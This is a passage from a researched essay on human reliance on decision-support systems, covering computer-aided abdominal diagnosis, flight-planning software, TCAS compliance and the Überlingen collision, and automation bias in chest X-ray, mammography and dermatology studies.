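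It is less clear whether the computer's advice helped. Its first choice was right in 68.2% of the cases it analysed. If doctors had copied that choice whenever the program ran, and otherwise done as well as those with the form alone, they would have been right about 65% of the time, almost exactly the figure observed. The calculation is rough, and learning could have produced the same result, but the figures contain no evidence that doctors were spotting the program's errors. The published results do not separate the cases in which doctor and program disagreed, so nobody can calculate uptake or resistance.

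A later trial by de Dombal's group suggests that doctors improved by learning. The form with computer feedback again did better than the form alone, but the form with a computer teaching package did at least as well as the form with feedback. If doctors can benefit as much from practising on a computer beforehand, computer advice on each patient is not essential.

In *How does computer-aided diagnosis improve the management of acute abdominal pain?*, Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter (1992) looked at which patients had benefited. They analysed 5,193 cases from one hospital, almost certainly the same Whipps Cross patients as in the eight-centre study, so their paper is not independent confirmation. The main benefit was accurate early diagnosis of non-specific pain, which fits the fall in admissions and unnecessary operations. This means the system helped mostly by giving doctors grounds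 not to admit patients or operate on them.

One objection to Sutton's proposal is that doctors might soon have stopped using the forms without a computer. Adams and colleagues thought it facile to credit the computer with the whole improvement, and described it as one part of a package that motivated inexperienced doctors to work correctly. Doctors can more easily justify filling in a long form at three in the morning if they get a diagnosis a few minutes later. Even with that incentive, and a trial protocol that required the form, doctors completed it for only 77.3% of patients.

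The best long-term evidence comes from Airedale, a district hospital in Yorkshire. McAdam, Brock and colleagues (1990), in *Twelve years' experience of computer-aided diagnosis in a district general hospital*, report on 5,512 cases. Junior doctors' accuracy rose by 10 to 15% in the first three years and stayed up for a decade, while the share of perforated appendices fell from 27% to 12.5%. Junior doctors move on after a few months, so the hospital must have passed the habit on to one group after another. In Leeds, the gains had faded soon after the trial closed. However, Airedale kept the whole package and had doctors keen enough to run it for twelve years, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether the computer itself made the difference.

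Hospitals with long experience of the system also reported that unnecessary operations and perforations became more common again when the computer was unavailable, even though staff still filled in the forms. If that is right, the computer did more than keep the forms in use, and Sutton's cheaper alternative would have lost part of the benefit. No trial tested his proposal by running forms and audit for years without a computer. The available evidence suggests that the form and feedback probably produced more than half of the benefit. The computer added a smaller amount, perhaps mainly because its prompt reply made careful examination seem worthwhile.

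### The program's accuracy away from Leeds

The program did not repeat its 1971 accuracy of 91.8% elsewhere. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested the program and an amended version at three Scottish hospitals and concluded that systems based on Bayes' rule had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

| Setting | Patients | Program right | Doctors right |
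|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds surgical unit, 1971 | 304 | 91.8% | 79.6% (most senior doctor) |
| Eight English hospitals (Adams and colleagues) | 5,739 | 68.2% | 56.7% (first doctor, form only, other patients) |
| Three Scottish hospitals (Sutton) | 6,962 | 48–59%; amended version 56–62% | 65% |
| A hospital in rural Norway | 77 | 53% | 65% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The original program in the Scottish test did not cover gynaecological or urological causes of pain, and Sutton left out cases without a definite diagnosis, which Adams and colleagues had counted as errors. The Norwegian sample was very small. Still, the program was much less accurate everywhere else than on the ward where its developers worked, and in two of the settings the doctors did better without it.

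Hasman gives two reasons why such a program becomes less accurate when it moves to another hospital. First, hospitals receive different patients. In the baseline period of the eight-centre study, 51% of patients at Leeds General Infirmary had non-specific pain, compared with 67% at Whipps Cross, where people came straight to the emergency department. In the invented example, if only 10 in 100 patients had appendicitis instead of 40, the woman with both findings would have a 54% chance of it, but a program still using the old frequencies would report 87.5%. Second, doctors elsewhere used the same terms differently, so "rebound" on the form no longer meant what it had meant in the database. Hasman considers the system potentially dangerous under these conditions, and doctors at a new site needed training before they could use it well.

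A house surgeon who is right half the time will be right more often if she blindly follows a program that is right two times in three, but a more experienced doctor who does the same may be right less often. In a later European project, some hospitals where senior doctors made the first assessment saw little improvement.

Few hospitals kept the system. In *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, Clyma and Lancaster (1993) followed its introduction in seven health districts of north-west England in 1987. After twelve months, only two districts still used it routinely. One obstacle was the time it took. Hasman puts a consultation with the desktop version at five minutes, far too long for a clinician with 15 to 20 patients a day. In a survey after the eight-centre study, almost a third of the doctors who answered found the system time-consuming when they were busy.

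He suspects that confidence was another. In a study of a system for treating fractures, junior doctors were more than 90% sure of their diagnoses before they consulted it, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct. A doctor that certain sees no reason to spend five minutes checking. In the eight hospitals, though, the cases that doctors kept off the computer because the diagnosis seemed obvious were at least easier ones. When the researchers ran those cases through the program afterwards, its overall accuracy rose to just over 70%.

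## Two aviation systems: a flight planner open to question and a collision warning to be obeyed

The Leeds trials did not show how doctors handled the program's mistakes. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied a similar question with 30 airline pilots, who planned routes around bad weather with a computer's help. In one case, the computer suggested a poor route. These pilots were free to question the advice and had time to do so. A pilot who hears a collision warning has only seconds to respond, and international rules require him to obey it even if an air traffic controller has told him to do the opposite.

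### Three versions of a flight planner

Airliners rarely follow their original route exactly, since a storm, a closed runway or a sick passenger can force a change. A route is a chain of named points on the map, called waypoints. The program displayed routes on a map of the United States, with the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. It also calculated flying time and fuel for up to four routes at once.

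In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one waypoint after another, and the program filled in altitudes, arrival time and fuel. The request version added a search tool that found the shortest route within the maximum turbulence and rain the pilot chose to accept. The automatic version had both tools, and as soon as the case opened it also displayed a route computed with the limits set to no turbulence and no rain.

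Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each version. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. They spent about half of a three-hour session learning the program, then worked through the same four cases in the same order. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. The table shows the pilots' choices.

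| Route chosen | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the computer's northern route (reasonable) | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 2: north of the storm (faster, less fuel) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Case 3: the computer's eastern route (poor) | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Case 4: north of the storm (faster, but the storm was moving that way) | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

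Case 3 was a summer flight from Cheyenne in Wyoming to San Antonio in Texas. Thunderstorms covered much of the way, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not fly above 33,000. The program proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow and merge, because it calculated as if the forecast were certain. When a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, it proposed a western route, which Layton and colleagues considered clearly better. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, calls this weakness brittleness. Designers cannot anticipate every situation, so a program that does well on ordinary cases may fail on an unusual one.

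Smith, McCoy and colleagues report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The counts were four pilots and one, in groups of ten. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about three times in ten (p = 0.30 on an exact test), so Case 3 alone is weak evidence. Case 1 is much stronger evidence, because the gap between two pilots and nine is very unlikely to be chance. The computed route in that case was reasonable, so accepting it did no harm, but the pilots' comments show how the gap came about.

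### What an early proposal changed

The pilots thought aloud while they worked. In Case 1, pilots who sketched their own routes north of the storm reached a waypoint where they had to decide whether to turn south towards their destination. They had to zoom in to choose the next leg, and then saw that the direct leg passed close to the storm's forecast position. Several wondered what would happen if the storm moved further north than forecast. Six of the ten chose a route with a wider margin.

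Pilots who received a complete route mostly looked at it on the national map, saw that it avoided the storm, compared time and fuel, and accepted it. They never had to decide about that one leg, so they rarely asked whether the forecast might be wrong. Four of the ten sketchers worked out routes both north and south of the storm, but none of the other 20 pilots did.

The three groups had looked at much the same data. In Case 1, nine sketchers and nine users of the automatic version displayed the weather radar, and nine of each displayed the weather fronts. The proposal had changed what they used the data for. Sketchers used the radar to find a safe next step, while pilots with a finished route used it to see whether anything was obviously wrong.

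Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" on the automation too shallow an explanation for this. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out at least one other kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them drew the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of the flight, and rejected it for that reason alone. With no other alternative in mind, they returned to the computer's eastern route without asking how reliable the forecast was there, so they tested their own route more strictly than the computer's. One of them said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen.

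Sketching did not guarantee a good route either. One sketcher arrived at the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the computer, by choosing each waypoint separately and never comparing whole routes. Another planned a route around the entire storm to the east, which used 24% more fuel than the western route. In Case 2, four sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three sketchers in that case had not looked at the wind map.

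Nobody recorded what the pilots with the automatic version would have chosen unaided, so uptake and resistance can only be estimated by comparison with the sketchers. In Case 2, where the advice was good, four of the ten sketchers went the slower way and nobody with the automatic version did, which suggests an uptake close to 100%. In Case 3, nine of ten sketchers avoided the poor route but only six of ten with the automatic version did, which suggests a resistance of about two-thirds. If every error counted equally, the advice would have done slightly more good than harm over these two cases. But the bad advice routed an aircraft between two thunderstorms, a more serious error than the loss of a few minutes and some fuel that the good advice prevented.

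Layton and colleagues suggest having the program compute the best route on each side of the storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them, but they add that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. The program could instead comment only after the user has made a plan, as the Stanford group intended for ONCOCIN and as a later blood-typing experiment tested. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares recommendations with a third approach, in which the system helps pilots assess their surroundings throughout a normal flight without recommending anything. It argues that a recommendation makes pilots reason backward from a proposed decision, much as the pilots in Case 1 did.

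Airlines now face this question in practice again. Kwon reports in *Aerospace America* that some dispatchers have AI software that searches weather and congestion data faster than a person can.

### How TCAS chooses a direction

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is a device on board an airliner that works independently of controllers on the ground. The general name for such systems is ACAS. About once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the change in distance from one reply to the next gives the closing speed. TCAS then estimates

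time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets flying towards each other might close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. At a distance of ten miles, they have 40 seconds before they meet. If one jet is overtaking the other at a closing speed of 90 knots, they have 40 seconds at one mile. This is why TCAS uses time and not distance alone. When the closing speed is very low, two aircraft can be dangerously close even when the calculated time is long, so TCAS also has a minimum distance. TCAS makes a similar calculation for altitude.

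When little time remains before a possible collision, TCAS first gives the crew a general warning to look out for the other aircraft and be ready. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", and an instrument shows how fast to do so. The time threshold for this advisory depends on altitude, from 15 seconds near the ground to 35 at cruising height. According to 50 Sky Shades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, crews train to respond within a few seconds.

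To choose between a climb and a descent, TCAS estimates the vertical gap each would leave between the two aircraft at their closest approach. It normally picks the direction that gives the larger gap and transmits the choice to the other aircraft, whose TCAS must then pick the opposite. If both units transmit the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on the aircraft's identification codes determines which one changes.

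The usual instruction is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from collision, and each crew responds after five seconds. If we ignore the time the aircraft take to reach that rate, one climbs 500 feet, the other descends 500 feet, and they pass 1,000 feet apart. If one crew does nothing, the gap is 500 feet. If one crew does the opposite of its instruction, both aircraft climb or both descend, and the gap is zero.

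### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone at two workstations. Maintenance had disabled part of his own warning system, and he noticed the conflict late.

The controller told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew descended. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, then repeated his own, and the Tupolev continued to descend. The aircraft collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people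 on board both planes.

The Tupolev's crew did review the advice. They had contradictory instructions from a machine and from a person who could see both aircraft on radar, had mentioned crossing traffic and had said everything twice. The Tupolev's flight manual also described the controller's instructions as a main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. In most other settings, their decision to follow the controller would have been sensible. But the right choice depended on the TCAS instruction to the Boeing, which they could not hear. A pilot who knows how TCAS coordinates its instructions can infer it, because if his own is "climb", the other aircraft's must be "descend".

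The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and also died. TCAS can reverse its instructions if the other aircraft moves the wrong way, but the version then in use did not do so when both aircraft were descending at nearly the same height.

The contradictory instructions contributed to the collision, Kaminski-Morrow reported four years later. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, had already changed its procedures in 2003 to explicitly require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. According to OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, the exception is when the aircraft faces a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew says the conflict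 is over.

TCAS version 7.1 later corrected the fault in the reversals, and the European Union required airliners to have it by the end of 2015. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, also studied whether to send TCAS instructions automatically to controllers' screens, so that a controller would not unknowingly contradict an instruction.

### How often pilots comply

The largest radar study, *What's Going On Up There?* by Drozdowski and Michalski of Eurocontrol, covered nine million flight hours over the core of Europe. It reports that crews followed only 38% of the advisories, while in 58% they did not respond sufficiently or flew in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal gives the split, eight seconds after the advisory, as nearly 24% not followed and 33% flown in the opposite direction.

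Other measurements are much less alarming.

| Evidence | How compliance was judged | Followed correctly | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar study | Vertical movement after 8 seconds | 38% | 33% |
| Earlier Eurocontrol data on some 800 incidents | Analysis of each response | about 75% | about 8% |
| Survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries | Pilots' own reports | at most 85% | 6% |
| Simulator runs | Compliance for the whole advisory | 68% of runs | not given |

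The second row comes from 50 Sky Shades and the third from a survey by EUROCONTROL and the airlines' association IATA. The simulator figure comes from Pritchett and Fleming's *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013), which also reports that pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average. Many of the runs without full compliance must therefore have involved short lapses.

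The eight-second limit explains part of the gap between radar and the other sources, since a crew that responded correctly after ten seconds counted as a failure. At 12 seconds the results were markedly better, but crews still did not fly almost a third of the advisories correctly. Compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the instructions lasted. About half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, despite a generous margin. The survey, by contrast, is likely to overstate compliance, because it depends on pilots noticing and admitting that they failed to comply. The true rate in daily flying probably lies between the radar and survey figures, and even the survey's figure is poor for a last defence. If 85% of crews comply and the two crews in an encounter act independently, both comply in only 72% of encounters.

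None of these figures measures whether pilots resist wrong advice. Radar shows what the aircraft did, but not what the pilot first intended or whether the instruction was necessary. Eurocontrol concedes that its study is "not well placed" to show whether safety suffers when pilots do not comply.

The radar study did not examine pilots' reasons. In the survey, the most common reason, at 45%, was that the crew could see the other aircraft. But at high speed it is hard to judge another aircraft's height and path by eye, and the aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered the warning. Even a pilot who judges both correctly doesn't know what the other crew is about to do.

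Other pilots misunderstand the instruction. Learmount, in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, describes an Airbus A319 whose pilot was climbing when TCAS announced "adjust vertical speed". He was meant to climb more slowly, but the wording left out the direction, and he climbed much faster and nearly collided with another aircraft. Version 7.1 replaced the instruction with "level off", which probably helped more than an explanation could have in the time available.

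Some crews get no instruction to follow because their TCAS is set to give only the general warning. According to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, about 50 aircraft a day flew with this setting for longer than the rules allow.

### Autopilots that fly the instruction

Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 jets to fly resolution advisories automatically, partly because it expected pilots to react too slowly or wrongly. This removes the delay and the risk of a misunderstanding. The crew can still intervene, but they don't have to decide whether to comply.

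In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator, an automatic response increased the share of advisories flown in full. But it greatly reduced compliance with one type, the crossing climb, in which an aircraft climbs through the altitude of the aircraft it is avoiding. This instruction looks wrong to a pilot who can see traffic above him, and some pilots may have taken over from the autopilot for that reason. If so, automation reduces routine delays, but pilots still decide whether to follow the advisories that are hardest to trust. Training also improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect.

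### When obeying is safer than reviewing

A pilot who reviews each instruction does better than one who always obeys only if the wrong instructions he corrects outnumber the right ones he rejects. If 99 of 100 instructions are right, he can correct at most one, so rejecting two right ones leaves him worse off than obeying. The more reliable the advice, the less a review can improve on it. EUROCONTROL's *The European Experience in the Implementation of ACAS II* reports that safety studies and operational experience show a significant safety benefit from the system, provided that crews operate it correctly.

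Reviewing advice also takes time. In the example with 25 seconds of warning, each second the pilot spends thinking reduces the separation by 25 feet. The flight-planning pilots could spend several minutes comparing routes and use only a little extra fuel.

The strongest reason to obey TCAS is coordination, which comparisons of user and system usually leave out. If two excellent pilots decide independently whether to climb or descend, and nothing favours either direction, they will choose the same one half the time. Better judgement does not solve this, because each pilot's right choice depends on the other's. A common rule does, but only if each pilot can count on the other to follow it. The Tupolev's crew broke this arrangement with the Boeing, thinking they were only choosing between two pieces of advice about their own aircraft.

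The consequences of false alarms matter too. If TCAS issues an unnecessary instruction, the aircraft usually moves a few hundred feet and then returns to its altitude. This is minor compared with a collision, so it makes sense for pilots to obey even when they suspect the warning is needless. Following a needless recommendation for surgery or for removing a child from a family would do much more harm, even if the program were just as reliable.

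The flight planner met none of these conditions. Its advice was poor in the unusual weather in which pilots most needed help, they had time to check it, no other crew depended on them to follow it, and a mistake could be dangerous. If pilots had been required to obey the planner, all ten who used the automatic version would have flown between the storms in Case 3.

Because crews are expected to obey TCAS, the search for errors has to take place outside the cockpit. No crew could have discovered the fault in TCAS's reversals during the 36 seconds between the first instruction and the collision, so engineers had to find it in recorded encounters and correct it for everyone. IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* gives guidance on how airlines can also look for poor pilot responses in their own flight data.

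The pilot still has much to understand, but he has to learn it before the flight. He must know what each instruction requires, that it takes precedence over the controller's, and that the other aircraft is probably receiving the opposite instruction. He must also know the few dangers that justify an override, so that he doesn't invent exceptions under pressure. MYCIN's WHY explained a single question in a single consultation, while the pilot's knowledge covers how the system works in every encounter. This knowledge gives him a reason to follow an instruction for a crossing climb that looks wrong to him.

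Training often leaves out that case. *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots practised crossing climbs and descents only about 30% of the time, and that about 5% of the pilots involved in an advisory that was not followed had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. EUROCONTROL recommends regular simulator sessions with realistic, unannounced encounters, since a pilot who expects a warning has already decided to obey it.

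## Chest X-rays and mammograms: wrong suggestions in experiments and in screening programmes

A doctor reading an X-ray usually has more time than a pilot who hears a collision warning, and no rule requires her to follow the computer. She can examine the same image and disagree. Developers often add a heatmap to help her see which parts of the image the software relied on. If the heatmap shows that the software based a diagnosis of pneumonia on something outside the lungs, she has good reason to reject the diagnosis. A University of Michigan team tested whether clinicians would notice such errors, using software it had deliberately made unreliable.

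### The Michigan trial of biased models

Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues published the trial in JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who looked after hospital patients in 13 US states. They worked through written cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient can have several of these at once, and each needs its own treatment. Participants saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged each disease separately. The software estimated how likely each was.

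According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the first two of the nine cases came without software and measured the participants' unaided accuracy. Six others came with the software's estimates, and one with the opinion of an imaginary colleague. In three of the six software cases, a normal model supplied all the estimates. In the other three, a biased model supplied the estimate for one disease. The trial's registration, in MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. One always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, and another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third always found COPD if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

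Real models can acquire faults of this kind from their training data. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on these records could learn to associate being female with a lower risk.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heatmap with each estimate and 231 to see the estimate alone. Without the software, participants judged 73.0% of the diagnoses correctly. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with the software, in percentage points.

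| | Estimate alone | Estimate with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered participants' accuracy by about eleven points. Heatmaps reduced that loss by about two points, which could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). The trial therefore gives no good evidence that heatmaps protect users, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, as participants more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have, which was the kind of mistake the biased models were built to make.

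Half of the software cases in the trial included a biased estimate, far more than a hospital would knowingly accept. On the trial's figures, software without heatmaps would still improve accuracy overall if biased estimates affected fewer than about one case in five, since four gains of 2.9 points roughly balance one loss of 11.3. With heatmaps, the limit would be about one case in three. This assumes that clinicians would react to rare errors as they did to frequent ones.

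### Why the heatmaps did not expose the bias

Some of the heatmaps for the biased pneumonia model highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age rather than infection. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought the heatmaps made the problem obvious, because the model was relying entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. The researchers had expected participants to notice this and ignore the model's estimate.

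Jabbour's own answer, as Malcom and Smith report it, is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A doctor who sees colour over the bones must know that it marks what influenced the estimate. She must then realise that bone can't be evidence of pneumonia, conclude that the estimate is worthless and not just that the picture looks odd, and make the diagnosis from the other findings. With MYCIN, users could at least read in the rules which conclusion followed from which fact. A heatmap shows only a location, so the user has to guess the inference. These heatmaps did not show that the model had diagnosed pneumonia because the patient was old.

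A heatmap that highlights the right area is not much reassurance either. A model that misclassifies the fluid of heart failure as pneumonia will highlight the lungs, as will a model that diagnoses pneumonia correctly. A heatmap can therefore expose a model that relies on the wrong part of the image, but not one that relies on the right part and misclassifies it. The Michigan team had built models that relied on the wrong part, so the heatmaps had a better chance of helping than they would have with many ordinary mistakes.

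Doctors may also have good reasons to pay little attention to heatmaps. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on diagnostic software, points out that such explanations are approximations calculated after the prediction. They can change after a very slight change to the image, and two methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction. An odd heatmap may therefore indicate a bad prediction or only a flaw in the heatmap itself.

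Users may follow advice even when they doubt it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 nurses and physicians read case descriptions with recommendations from an LLM. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). Most of the participants were nurses, who do not usually make such diagnoses. Likewise, the Michigan participants were not image specialists, and radiologists might have learned more from the heatmaps.

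Explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning have had mixed results in the diagnosis of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the software's answer alone raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations did not improve it significantly further. In the later *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, though only 34 of the dermatologists did better with explanations and 20 did worse.

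### Hiding the wrong estimates

If clinicians can't recognise a bad estimate, the software could withhold it, which developers call selective prediction. They have mostly tested it by calculation, assuming that a doctor who gets no estimate decides as she would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases.

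Each clinician treated three patients without software and then six with it. About half the clinicians saw all the estimates. For the others, the software replaced its wrong estimates with a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which estimates to hide, and also hid a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect filter. No real product could identify its own errors so well. The table covers only diagnoses whose estimates the researchers had marked as potentially harmful.

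| | No software | Wrong estimate shown | Estimate withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the disease who got treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the disease who got none | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the estimates prevented the additional needless treatments. But clinicians left as many sick patients untreated as when they saw wrong estimates, and significantly more than when they worked without software. They may have taken a missing estimate to mean that the disease was absent, although each of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diseases for which the software gave an estimate came to mind more easily. They add that, in respiratory failure, failing to treat may do more harm than treating needlessly.

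Clinicians who had used decision support before recovered all the accuracy they had lost to wrong estimates, while those without this experience recovered only 3 of 12 points. Using such software may have taught the experienced clinicians what a missing estimate means. But they were also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate these influences.

### The Cologne experiment with planted errors

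In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what happens next to the patient. Every mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from new software, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

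| Readers | Correct category after a right suggestion | Correct category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiologists' society that published the study. They resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues, but still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Readers made these errors even though the display included a heatmap they could switch on and off. The study had no comparison group without the heatmap, so it can't show whether the heatmap made errors rarer or more common.

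The radiologists never read the mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the gap between 79.7% and 19.8% accuracy in the table is the benefit of right suggestions. If an inexperienced reader alone would have chosen the correct category 60% of the time, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40, leaving about a third of the correct answers she would have given unaided. The real unaided accuracy could be higher or lower. After right suggestions, the results were nearly equal, probably because the suggestions lifted the less experienced readers to the level of the others.

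A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer. The two lowest categories for a completed assessment both mean no sign of cancer, so confusing them does not change the woman's care. Inexperienced readers were more likely than the other groups to follow a suggested category that was too high, and the usual harm of that mistake is an unnecessary further examination.

In a smaller experiment, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without software while a device tracked their eyes. Sánchez reports that, on the cancers the software had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. As in the later Michigan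 study, the readers seem to have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had only ten readers and a test set full of errors.

### Dermatologists who rarely changed their minds

The radiologists in Cologne followed too much wrong advice, but German dermatologists in another experiment followed hardly any advice at all. Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 24 pictures of skin lesions to 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. For each picture, they first set a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign", then saw the software's rating on the same scale and could change their own. They knew that the software was right about 80% of the time, but not which 5 of the 24 pictures it got wrong.

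The dermatologists gave their own answers before seeing the advice, so both of Schemmer and colleagues' rates can be calculated. Uptake of correct advice was 10.0% and resistance to wrong advice was 85.6%. Accuracy rose by one percentage point, to about 65%. A dermatologist who always followed the software would have been right 79% of the time.

Küper concludes that the dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. This conclusion rests on a measure called the weight of advice:

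weight = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A doctor who moves from 70 to 75 when the software's position is 83 has moved 5 of the 13 points towards that position, which is a weight of 0.38. The average weight was only very slightly greater for correct advice than for incorrect advice, and both averages round to 0.1.

The published counts of changed diagnoses suggest the opposite. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the software was right, and she switched to the right answer in 139 (10%). In 569 cases, she was right at first and the software was wrong, and she switched to the wrong answer in 82 (14%). So in switches between right and wrong answers, the dermatologists showed no sign of telling good advice from bad. Their accuracy still improved slightly, because the software was right in most of the disagreements. The two measures can differ because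 the weight also counts small movements that don't change the diagnosis. Küper also treated any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some switches were only a shift from uncertainty to a clear opinion.

Several differences in study design could each help explain why the dermatologists relied on the software so much less than the radiologists did. The dermatologists had already recorded an answer they could stick to. They also knew that one suggestion in five would be wrong, whereas the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The radiologists had to choose among several finely distinguished mammogram categories, so a suggestion could more easily sway their choice. Experience made some difference within both groups, but the more experienced dermatologists did not gain significantly more or less accuracy than the others. The dermatologists' high resistance came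 mainly from ignoring the software.

### The Swedish screening trial

None of these participants were making decisions about a current patient's care. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested software in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. It randomly assigned women either to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to a method in which software helped divide the work.

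The software gave each mammography examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored from 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious spots on the higher-scoring examinations. Radiologists decided which women to call back.

This accounts for most of the time saved. The usual method requires 2,000 readings for 1,000 women. The software-supported method needed about 1,116, which is 44.2% fewer, so only about 116 women in 1,000 had a second reader.

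Sánchez summarises the trial's three reports. The first was a safety check on 80,033 women. The radiologists using software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual method, a difference just short of statistical significance. They called back slightly more women (2.2% against 2.0%), but the share of false alarms was 1.5% in both groups. The second covered all 105,934 women and showed a clear increase in detection. The third added interval cancers, which appear between a negative screening result and the next screening.

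| | Software-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly given a clear result (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

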